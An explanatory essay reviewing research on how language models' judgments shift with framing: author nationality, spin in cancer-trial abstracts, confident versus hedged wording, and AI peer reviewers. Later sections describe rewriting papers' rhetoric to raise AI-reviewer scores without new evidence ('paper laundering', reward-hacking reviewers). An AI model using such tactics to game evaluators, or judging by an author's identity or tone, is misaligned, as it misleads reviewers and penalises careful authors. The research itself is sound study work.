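In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested how much an author's identity matters by changing only the stated author of a text. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. All four then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

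Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from the US, France or China, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. Models had written all the statements, so every attribution to a person was false.

With no author named, average agreement was above 90%. The label "a person" made little difference, raising o3-mini's agreement by 0.67 points and slightly lowering that of the other three, so the models did not defer to human authors in general. "A person from China" lowered agreement in all four. The effect was largest for politics and international relations, which covered Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza:

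| Model | Change in agreement compared with no stated author |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

Each of these averages covers 600 statements, so chance is a poor explanation for the larger ones.

One statement, written by Grok 2, argued for recognising Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the stated author was "a person" and 0% when the stated author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the lower rating was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the stated author was "a person from the USA". Its explanation was that the proposal did not match the American healthcare system.

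Germani and Spitale suggest that the models infer what view to expect from the named author and judge the text by that view. The differences between topics support this. The Chinese label lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 23.2 points on Ukraine but raised it by 1.2 on Gaza, and had no visible effect on environmental topics. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement for Taiwan's independence was 50% when no author was named and 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek itself, "a LLM from China", as the author.

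An author's nationality can be relevant to some claims. Someone from China may know more about working in a Chinese newsroom, and may also be less free to criticise it. But these statements argued for a position, and the models could read the whole argument, so the nationality label should have added little. If anything, it should probably have raised agreement with the Taiwan statement, because someone who argues against their own government's position is unlikely to be doing so out of loyalty to it.

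The size of the fall is also hard to defend. A rating of agreement is not a probability, but if it were, a fall from 85% to less than 0.5% would require the Chinese label to be over 1,000 times as likely if the position were wrong as if it were right. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek judged whether the statement was typical of Chinese authors. That is a reasonable question, but it has almost no bearing on whether to agree with the statement.

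These results are evidence that models can give an author's identity the wrong weight. They don't refute the view that some deference is correct, because none of the labels identified an author who knew more about the topic. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Spitale concludes that models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it measured agreement on disputed questions and had no correct answers to score the models against. But it does give organisations a good reason to withhold an author's nationality from the model when it is irrelevant to the question.

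## Whether recognising a slanted account protects the model from it

A model may recognise that Owen's complaint is one-sided and still conclude from it that Marta punished him. The four views imply different answers about how likely this is. If deferring to an author is a sensible response to evidence, a model that recognises a slant should discount it, and its conclusion should hardly change when the document also contains the relevant evidence. If models side with narrators out of habit, or respond directly to wording, they could recognise the slant every time and still follow it. If models impose their own frame, they should reach much the same conclusion from both versions, whether or not they notice the slant.

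Medical research is a good place to test this because the abstract of a clinical trial usually contains both the authors' interpretation and the main numbers behind it. Spin is also common. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts, depending on the field, among trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

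### Cancer trials described with and without spin

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 language models 30 pairs of abstracts that Boutron and colleagues had prepared for a 2014 study of human experts. Each pair describes a cancer trial with at least 100 patients and no statistically significant result on any primary outcome (a main measure the trial was designed to test). One version keeps the original wording, which overstated the treatment's benefit. The other is rewritten to remove that spin and differs in length by no more than 25 words. Both use names such as "treatment A" so that readers can't rely on what they already know about a drug.

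One of the trials compared two drugs in 400 women with advanced breast cancer:

| | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
| **Main result** | A "was as effective as" B | A "was not more effective than" B |
| **Main figures** | Hazard ratio 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14); median time to progression 5.4 months with A, 3.4 with B | The same |
| **Figures in one version only** | Clinical benefit in 42.2% with A, 36.1% with B; median response lasted 19.0 months with A, 10.8 with B | Median time to treatment failure 4.6 months with A, 3.3 with B; deaths 35.4% with A, 33.5% with B |
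| **Conclusion** | A was "at least as effective" and offers another treatment option | A "was not more effective than" B |

The hazard ratio compares how fast the cancer progressed in the two groups. A ratio of 0.92 means it progressed at an 8% lower rate with A, but the margin of error runs from 26% lower to 14% higher. The trial therefore couldn't establish which drug was better, and the figures don't justify the phrase "at least as effective".

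### Detecting spin and rating the treatment

The researchers first gave the models a short definition of spin and asked whether each abstract contained any. Accuracy averaged 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 97%, followed by GPT-4o Mini with 85%. Some models scored about 50% because they gave the same answer for every abstract. The seven models specialised in medicine averaged 63%, about the same as general open models.

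A fuller prompt can probably raise these figures. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories, and the model classified 60 abstracts from Boutron and colleagues' study with 95.8% accuracy. All of its errors were false alarms.

In a separate request, Yun and colleagues asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, based on each abstract. Ratings were 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract contained spin. In the 2014 study, the experts, who included clinicians and cancer researchers, rated the treatments only 0.71 points higher. The increase was larger than the experts' for all 22 models and ranged from 1.24 to 6.05 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised spin almost every time it was asked, but its ratings were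 still 2.50 points higher for abstracts with spin.

So these models could often recognise spin when asked without using that ability when they rated the treatment. Something similar may happen in people. When the abstract contained spin, the experts rated the trials 0.59 points less rigorous, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem, but they still thought the treatment was more beneficial.

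### How much of the shift is a mistake

The abstracts are not perfectly matched. In the breast cancer example, the version with spin includes two extra comparisons that favour A, and the other version includes the death rates, which slightly favour B. A careful reader might reasonably rate the two versions somewhat differently. But the experts judged abstracts with the same differences, and their ratings shifted by only 0.71 points, so the extra figures probably explain little of the models' 3.38-point shift.

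The comparison with experts is also weakened because people and models may use a ten-point scale differently. If models tend to spread their ratings over twice as much of the scale, their shifts will look twice as large even if the spin affects them no more than it affects experts. Dividing each shift by the overall spread of that rater's scores would help correct for this.

The question is also ambiguous when a trial compares two active drugs. If B works and A is about as good, A would benefit patients even though it "was not more effective". The right rating isn't obvious, but it should be nearly the same for both versions. When the abstract already gives the main figures, a reader should learn little more from the authors' optimism.

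Position bias is an unlikely cause, because both versions present the same sections in the same order. The models could still be responding mostly to the last sentence, which in one version states that the treatment was not more effective. Removing the conclusions from both versions would test this. If the shift disappeared, the models would be relying on the stated conclusion. If it remained, the spin in the results section would be enough to cause it.

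### Spin that survives in plain-language summaries

Yun and colleagues also asked all 22 models to explain each abstract in language a fifth grader (about age ten) could understand. Three of the models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. The table compares how much framing shifted these ratings with how much it shifted the same three models' ratings from the original abstracts.

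| Judge | Shift when rating abstracts | Shift when rating summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

The shifts in the second column are almost unchanged, so by this measure the summaries kept nearly all of the slant. The size of the shift depended much more on which model judged the summaries than on which one wrote them. No people rated the summaries, so the study can't show how far they would mislead a patient.

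A summary can keep the slant even when it reports the main result correctly. OpenBioLLM 70B summarised two versions of an abstract about a trial of a brain tumour treatment, one with spin and one without. Both summaries include the finding that patients did not live longer or stay independent for longer. The summary of the version with spin ends with the statement that the treatment "did help lower the risk of the tumors returning". The other mentions the same benefit but ends with the conclusion that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes.

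The parent in the prompt asked what the passage meant, so a summary could reasonably keep the authors' emphasis if it attributed that emphasis to them. But a family reading the summary to learn about the treatment may not realise that the main result was disappointing.

Training may encourage models to keep spin. *Less is More* (2026) points out that datasets for training scientific summarisers commonly treat a paper's own abstract as the ideal summary, even though abstracts can contain spin. A model trained on such data would learn to reproduce the author's emphasis. Abstracts can also state results more strongly than other sections do. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model assess how strongly different sections of each paper stated its main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the abstract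 and conclusion tended to make stronger claims than the discussion.

### Telling the model about the spin

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of making the models use what they knew about spin. In one, the prompt stated correctly whether the abstract contained spin. In another, it stated what the model itself had answered in the detection test, right or wrong. In the third, the model answered the detection question and then rated the treatment in the same response. These are the framing shifts for the average model and for five individual ones:

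| Model | No mention of spin | Correct label | Model's own label | Detects, then rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of all 22** | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |

The most direct test of whether recognition is enough is to tell each model correctly whether the abstract contains spin. More than half of the average shift remained when models had this information, and Llama 3 70B hardly changed. Asking models to detect spin first reduced the shift more on average, although AlpaCare overcorrected and rated the treatments lower when the abstract contained spin.

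It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from recognising spin, because all three prompts also defined spin and told the model to be more sceptical of any abstract that contained it. The researchers did not test this advice without a label or a detection question, so the advice may account for much of the improvement.

The models may also have applied a simple penalty without examining the results any more closely. Suppose a model takes *d* points off its rating whenever the prompt states that an abstract contains spin. With correct labels, the shift falls by *d*. With the model's own labels, it falls by

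(2*a* − 1) *d*

where *a* is the model's detection accuracy, because some of the penalties now fall on the version without spin. The correct label reduced GPT-4o Mini's shift by 1.77 points, and its detection accuracy was 0.85, so its own labels should reduce the shift by about 1.24. The actual reduction was 1.30.

A penalty of this kind would be risky, since an honest abstract with a false label would lose just as many points. Researchers could test for this penalty by giving the models false labels. A model that bases its rating on the results should change it much less than one that relies on the label.

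This explanation doesn't show why detecting spin first worked better than a correct label. Some models may have answered "yes" for both versions and rated both lower, which could push the ratings together near the bottom of the scale. In one example, GPT-4o Mini rated a treatment at 7 from the version with spin and 3 from the version without. When it had to detect spin first, both ratings fell, to 4 and 2.

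All of these prompts also told the models not to explain their ratings. A model that could reason about the primary outcome before giving a rating might do better, with or without a warning about spin.

### Weaker effects in other branches of medicine

Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on 150 abstracts in which human reviewers had found spin, drawn from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, following the instructions that Boutron and colleagues had given to people.

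The average benefit rating was 1.99 points higher with spin. Giving the models correct labels reduced this difference to 1.05 points, but it was 2.00 when they used their own labels. Detecting spin first helped less than it had with the cancer trials. The models' labels were only 60% accurate on average. If the penalty explanation is right, labels this unreliable would reduce the difference by only about 0.2 points.

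The spin in these abstracts may have been milder, or GPT-4o may have failed to remove all of it. The models may also have found GPT-4o's prose more convincing, which would raise their ratings of the versions without spin and make the shift look smaller. No experts rated these pairs, so the models' shift can't be compared with a human one. Still, most of the models shifted in the expected direction, so the effect is unlikely to be limited to 30 cancer trials.

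### Newer models and the trial's main result

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer ones. The closest evidence comes from a simpler task, deciding whether a trial succeeded on its primary outcome.

Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, gave this task to three OpenAI models, using abstracts of 250 cancer trials. The best model, o1, was right 92% of the time when it read only the authors' conclusions and 97% of the time when it read the title and full abstract. It judged ten failed trials successful from the conclusions alone but not from the full abstract. In six of these, the conclusions left out the primary endpoint. In another two, the conclusions correctly named the better treatment but didn't make clear that it was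 the control, which is unclear writing rather than spin.

When o1 could see the results, it usually got the main result right even if the conclusions were misleading. That doesn't show it would rate the treatment's benefit correctly. A model could correctly report that a trial missed its primary endpoint and still overrate the treatment because the authors emphasised a secondary outcome.

Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 250 trials. They were right 96% to 97% of the time. When Windisch edited the abstracts to reverse the main result, the models followed the new text in 96% to 99% of cases, so they were not just remembering famous trials. But the edits changed both the results and the conclusions of every abstract, so the two always agreed. Reversing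 only the results would show whether a current model follows the results or the conclusions.

### Recognising an unreliable narrator

In a personal account like Owen's, there are usually no trial results to check the wording against. A model has to judge the narrator from the story itself, and older models found this difficult. For *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) collected 817 short first-person texts from fiction, blogs, hotel reviews and the Reddit forum for personal conflicts. Annotators who had studied English literature labelled each text for three kinds of unreliability:

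- **Signs of doubt in the narrator's own words**, such as an admission of bias, a contradiction or a phrase like "it's hard to remember".
- **A conflicting point of view**, such as another character who disagrees, or a past self whom the narrator describes as unreliable and still resembles.
- **A resemblance to a familiar unreliable character**: a naïf, a madman, a rogue or a clown.

The researchers tried six models with several methods, including worked examples and extra training. The best scores for the three tasks, averaged over the four sources, were about 64, 36 and 31 out of 100. The score weights every category equally, so a model can't do well by ignoring the rare ones. The tasks have two, three and five categories, so random guessing would score about 50, 33 and 20 if the categories were equally common. The models did only slightly better than random guessing on conflicting points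 of view. The one reasoning model, o3-mini, did no better than the others, with best scores of 44, 32 and 17.

These results are only indirect evidence about slanted accounts. The study's definitions exclude narrators who deliberately mislead, and they treat repeated hedging as a sign of unreliability. By that criterion, a careful version of Owen's complaint, full of "I think" and "maybe", would count as less reliable than his confident one, even though it might be fairer to Marta. The study also didn't ask the models what had happened in each story, so it can't show whether they believed the narrators they failed to identify as unreliable.

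### Broad claims that don't look slanted

Ordinary scientific prose can also overstate a finding without obvious spin. A common example is the generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category that doesn't specify how many people it applies to, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees and two models interpreted 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense and in a hedged form, for example with "might".

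Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to use it or read more about it ("impact"). The table shows how ratings of the generic versions differed from laypeople's.

| Group | Generality | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
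| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |

Both models were more accepting than laypeople, who were more accepting than the relevant experts. These differences reflect overall generosity rather than an effect of framing. When the wording changed from the present to the past tense, psychologists lowered their generality ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople did, while the models' ratings moved 0.20 and 0.28 points in the other direction relative to laypeople. The models seem not to have responded to a cue that made the experts more cautious.

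There is no correct rating for these conclusions, and experts can be too cautious, but the models' preferences could affect what they write. Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a moderately strong result. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. Most people preferred "this study suggests", as did DeepSeek. A model that favours generics may leave an author's caution out of a summary, making the summary more confident than its source.

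### Checking each claim against its evidence

A model asked whether a whole document is slanted has to decide what to compare with what. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) breaks the task into steps. It takes claims from the abstract and introduction of a machine-learning paper, searches the rest of the paper for relevant text, tables and figures, and scores each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated).

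To build the system, eight models annotated 10,641 claims from 872 papers. They scored each claim from the paper alone and again after reading each peer reviewer's comments. Reading the comments raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. Two researchers with PhD-level expertise then rated 30 of the claims. Agreement between the human and automated scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

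In a small demonstration, James and colleagues wrote several versions of a claim about embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent sentences, and kept the evidence the same:

| Claim | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| The researchers "formally prove" that training makes embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| Embeddings show a "consistent inward movement", which "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.6 |
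| Embeddings move towards the origin, and more areas become better defined | 0.2 |
| Observations "suggest" that this movement is one of several influences | 0.1 |

The scores fall as the claims become more modest, as they should in a useful measure. However, the claims differ in substance as well as tone, since a formal proof is a different achievement from an observation. In the larger test, the best models without special training reached an agreement of only 0.49 with the average annotation, where 1 is perfect, and the best specially trained model reached 0.58. The eight annotators were also models, so the standard would include any overconfidence they shared.

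Even an accurate overstatement score wouldn't guarantee a sound conclusion. The score is a more detailed version of the label that Yun and colleagues gave their models, and most of the shift remained even when that label was correct. James and colleagues did not test whether a model that sees the scores reaches the same verdict on a boldly written paper as on a cautious one.

The method also can't detect what the authors left out of the paper. In a medical trial, they may have planned to measure one outcome and then reported another that looked better, which is called outcome switching. Detecting it requires a record of the original plan and a judgment about whether the two outcomes match. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open models on that judgment, using 2,496 pairs of outcomes. A vote between three models was right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for always answering "different".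 The models could also explain their answers, but about one in ten explanations contained invented information.

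## Whether AI reviewers follow an author's confidence or the evidence

The cancer-trial abstracts were short, and the models that judged them date from 2024 or earlier. Peer review allows a test on full papers with much newer models. In peer review, researchers read a paper submitted to a journal or conference, list its strengths and weaknesses, and score it to help the organisers decide whether to accept it. An AI reviewer is a language model that does the same job. The AAAI conference, a large meeting on AI research, tried out AI-written reviews in its official process for 2026, according to Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*

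A paper's author is a narrator with a stake in the verdict, as Owen is, but the paper also contains its methods and results. A reviewer that can follow this evidence should learn little more from the author's tone, so its score should be about the same whether the author writes that an experiment "demonstrates" something or "suggests" it.

### The same papers in confident and cautious language

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested this on 504 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), half of which the conference had accepted. Claude Opus 5 wrote two new versions of each paper and was told to keep every claim, number and citation. The confident version had fewer hedges (words such as "may" and "likely") and more boosters (words such as "clearly" and "certainly"), while the cautious version had more hedges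 and fewer boosters. Six models then reviewed one version at a time and rated it from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Ratio | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
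| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |

All six reviewers favoured the confident versions. The ratios exaggerate this preference because they leave out ties, and Claude gave both versions the same score 54% of the time. The accept or reject decisions are easier to interpret. Claude's acceptance rate was 18.2 percentage points higher for the confident versions, and its flip rate was 23.8%. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision because they accepted nearly everything.

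The preference appeared among both accepted and rejected papers. With Claude, it also remained large under three shorter versions of the reviewing instructions.

The comparison is fair only if both versions report the same science. Automatic measures of similarity to the original were all above 0.99 out of 1, but high scores were easy to reach because over 70% of the sentences were unchanged. On a stricter check of factual consistency, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. The cautious versions' score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters before comparing the texts.

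Some sample rewrites change the meaning slightly. In a passage from the researchers' own paper, "the rewrite should preserve" the scientific content became "the rewrite preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a claim of success. The cautious version of the same passage changed "evaluate" to "attempt to assess", which suggests the attempt might have failed. A reviewer could reasonably respond a little to such changes.

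Claude Opus 5 also rewrote the papers with features that linguists associate with native or non-native academic English, all of it grammatical. This made little difference: reviewers favoured the native-like versions 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native ones, and none of these ratios was statistically significant. The reviewers could detect the difference, because when the researchers told them to give weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 favoured the native-like version 6.8 times as often and Claude 4.3 times. Confidence mattered more than native-like style when the two conflicted. Claude scored confident non-native versions above cautious native ones in 24% of cases, and the reverse in 4%.

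### A penalty for hedging more than a reward for confidence

The cautious versions differed from the originals much more than the confident ones did. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6. For a 6,000-word paper, that is about 9 hedges in the original, 5 in the confident version and 82 in the cautious one. Few researchers hedge that much, so the experiment mostly compares fairly ordinary papers with very heavily hedged ones.

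The scores for the unedited papers confirm this:

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, and by small margins. Claude and Gemini preferred the originals. Hedging every sentence is therefore likely to lower a paper's score, while adding confident language to an ordinary paper probably won't raise it with most of these models.

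Gemini scored rewritten papers 0.55 points lower than the originals, more than twice the gap between its scores for the confident and cautious versions. One possible reason is that the rewrites left out every mention of an appendix, as instructed, which may have made them look less complete.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues edited the finished versions using word lists and fixed rules to separate the effects of hedges from those of boosters. The table shows how often three reviewers scored the edited text higher and how often lower.

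| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7% higher, 23% lower | 6% higher, 39% lower | 26% higher, 40% lower |
| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14% higher, 15% lower | 14% higher, 23% lower | 28% higher, 31% lower |
| Add boosters to the cautious version | 7% higher, 21% lower | 12% higher, 23% lower | 22% higher, 37% lower |

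Adding hedges lowered the scores, as the researchers expected. But adding boosters to the cautious version also lowered them, and for GPT-5.5 and Gemini it did so about as often as adding hedges did. A program that inserts words by rule can easily produce clumsy or contradictory sentences, which may explain part of both results. The main comparison is better evidence of a penalty for hedging, because a capable model wrote both versions in fluent prose.

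### Comparison with run-to-run variation

To measure how much scores vary between runs, the researchers had every model review each of 10 papers 10 times and calculated the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical score falls from that paper's average. The table also compares the flip rate for confidence with the flip rate for native and non-native English.

| Reviewer | Average shift, confident minus cautious | Run-to-run standard deviation | Flip rate, confidence | Flip rate, native or non-native English |
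|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 23.8% | 16.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 27.5% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.22 | 1.24 | 25.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For every reviewer, the average effect of confidence is smaller than one standard deviation of the random variation in its scores, so a single author's score depends more on luck than on tone. But luck averages out over many papers. The difference between two Claude reviews of the same text has a standard deviation of about 0.69 (0.49 × √2). Over 504 papers, the uncertainty in the average difference falls to about 0.03 (0.69 / √504), so chance can't plausibly explain a shift of 0.41.

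The language comparison can serve as a control for the flip rates because it produced no clear lean. Based on that control, most of Gemini's and GLM's flips in the confidence comparison would probably have happened anyway. Claude's flip rate was about 8 points higher in the confidence comparison than in the language comparison, and its flips were much more one-sided, going from a 7.5% to 8.5% split in the language comparison to 21.0% to 2.8% in the confidence comparison.

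### Claims of novelty and emphasis on results

Confidence is only one part of how an author frames a paper. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, varied six features of the writing in 120 ICLR papers, chosen to cover the full range of scores from human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced 4,080 rewrites, most of which pushed a single feature in one direction or the other. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the originals and the rewrites. These are the average changes in score, out of 10, compared with the original paper:

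| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable results and comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty and other claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the list of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
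| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The AI reviewers' ratings depended most on what the author claimed and which results the author stressed. The share of reviews with a rating of 6 or more was 13 percentage points higher when a paper emphasised its results than when it played them down, and 12 points higher when it was assertive about its novelty. For novelty and scope, modest claims lowered ratings more than assertive claims raised them. Sophisticated prose made almost no difference, which fits the weak effect of native-like English.

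These rewrites changed more than tone, and could alter captions, tables and the interpretation of results. The automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, equations and code. The study told the rewriting models to preserve the findings but did not require each sentence to keep its meaning. The result for emphasis is therefore harder to attribute to tone alone than the difference between the confident and cautious versions.

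A model's preference for its own prose doesn't explain the pattern, since the same models wrote the stronger and weaker versions. GPT-5.5 also didn't favour its own rewrites as a reviewer. Under the standard instructions, when each rewriting model strengthened all six features at once, GPT-5.5 scored its own rewrites an average of 0.01 points below the originals and Opus's rewrites an average of 0.09 points above them.

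The change in score also depended on the reviewer's initial score. With the standard instructions, emphasising the results raised the score by 1.05 points on average for papers that had first received 1 to 3, but lowered it by 0.19 for papers that had received 8 to 10. Much of this may be regression to the mean. If a reviewer's scores for a paper vary between 3 and 6, and the reviewer happens to give the original a 3, its next score will probably be higher even if nobody edits the paper. Li and colleagues mention this possibility, and another of their results supports it. When they grouped the papers by human scores, which don't contain the AI reviewer's random error, the effect didn't consistently rise or fall with quality.

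The researchers also tried a stricter prompt, which required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average score for the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to framing. The average score gap between stronger and weaker emphasis on results grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points, and the gap for novelty grew from 0.47 to 0.61. The gaps may have grown partly because the lower scores left more room for papers to move up.

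These averages are stable. When GPT-5 mini reviewed the papers three times instead of once, its average effects changed by only 0.04 points. But the reviewers hardly agreed on which papers gained from rewriting, so an average effect poorly predicts how rewriting will affect a particular paper.

### Whether the reviewers are rewarding clarity

A higher score for a better-written paper isn't necessarily a mistake, because conferences ask reviewers to assess presentation. Li and colleagues accept that clarity legitimately matters. A paper with 82 hedges is tiresome to read, and a good editor would remove most of them.

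The separate scores for each criterion help to test this defence. If clarity were the explanation, a change in style should mainly affect the clarity score. This happened with native-like English, and it is how a fair reviewer should treat style. Four of the six reviewers rated it clearer, but their scores for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed, nor did the overall ratings.

Confident language, by contrast, raised the scores for soundness, significance and evidence from all six reviewers, but only Claude, GLM and GPT-5.5 also rated the confident version clearer. Clarity therefore doesn't explain why Gemma, Qwen and Gemini scored the science higher. It may partly explain Claude's scores, since Claude gave the confident version the higher clarity score 10 times as often as the cautious one.

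In the study of six features, changes in the overall score also followed changes in the soundness and contribution scores more closely than changes in the presentation score. The effect of emphasis on results is easier to defend than the effect of novelty. The instructions for stronger emphasis on results also asked the rewriting model to clarify which methods, datasets and metrics the authors were comparing, and rewarding that clarity is partly a reviewer's job. The instructions for novelty asked only for more assertive claims.

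In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) use "paper laundering" to mean rewriting a paper fully automatically to suit an AI reviewer, without new experiments. They respond to the defense that this makes papers clearer. They argue that the changes serve the reviewer's preferences rather than the paper's substance, and that authors risk plagiarizing without knowing it. Even if each paper became clearer, papers would also become more alike. This is a good argument against the practice, but a reviewer could still be right to give a clearer paper a higher score.

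### What a hedge can tell a reviewer

Another defence is that hedges are informative, because authors often hedge when they have doubts. Thelwall found that claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences, where results tend to be less certain, and strongest in formal sciences. Hedges were also less common in a fractals journal and an electronics journal, perhaps because they are unnecessary for mathematical results.

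Confident wording can also be a sign of overstatement. James and colleagues found that overstated claims contained more words such as "guaranteed", "completely" and "exactly". But models assigned most of the overstatement scores and could see the wording, so they may have treated the words themselves as signs of exaggeration.

Neither pattern justifies a large shift when the reviewer can see the results, which are the same in both versions. A small shift could be reasonable, but Claude accepts 21.0% of papers only in the confident version, so it is probably giving tone too much weight. This would also penalise authors for being appropriately careful.

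### Weak evidence and faulty reasoning

An author's description can even lead AI reviewers to see a weakness as a strength. Yang and colleagues revised the presentation of over 500 papers without changing their methods, experiments, figures or numerical results. Scores from three AI reviewers rose by an average of 1.21 points on a 10-point scale. The researchers were looking for revisions that would score well, so this increase is closer to what a determined author could gain than to the effect of ordinary framing.

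In one clear case of viewpoint adoption, a reviewer had criticised a paper for using "only two datasets". The revised paper described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the new review repeated that phrase as a strength. The rating rose from 3 to 6.

The reviewers viewed a paper's strengths more favorably after 86.1% of revision rounds, but criticized its weaknesses more harshly after 31.6%. The evidence also limited how far better presentation could raise a score. When a paper's experiments were thin, its score usually stopped rising at around 5.0 to 5.5.

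The opposite test is to damage the evidence while keeping the tone. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, distinguish a paper's soundness, meaning whether its results support its conclusions, from how convincing it is. They used a language model to introduce faults into nearly 150 AI papers. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause, some added an improvement that the experiments had not shown, and others weakened a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. For comparison, they also made harmless edits, such as changes to spelling and layout.

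If the reviewers had noticed the faults, they should have written more negative reviews and focused more on soundness. On average, the faults had no significant effect. The reviewers may still have noticed some of them, and one altered result can be hard for anyone to spot in a full paper. But the researchers targeted each paper's most important findings, where a fault should matter most. Newer AI reviewers may do better.

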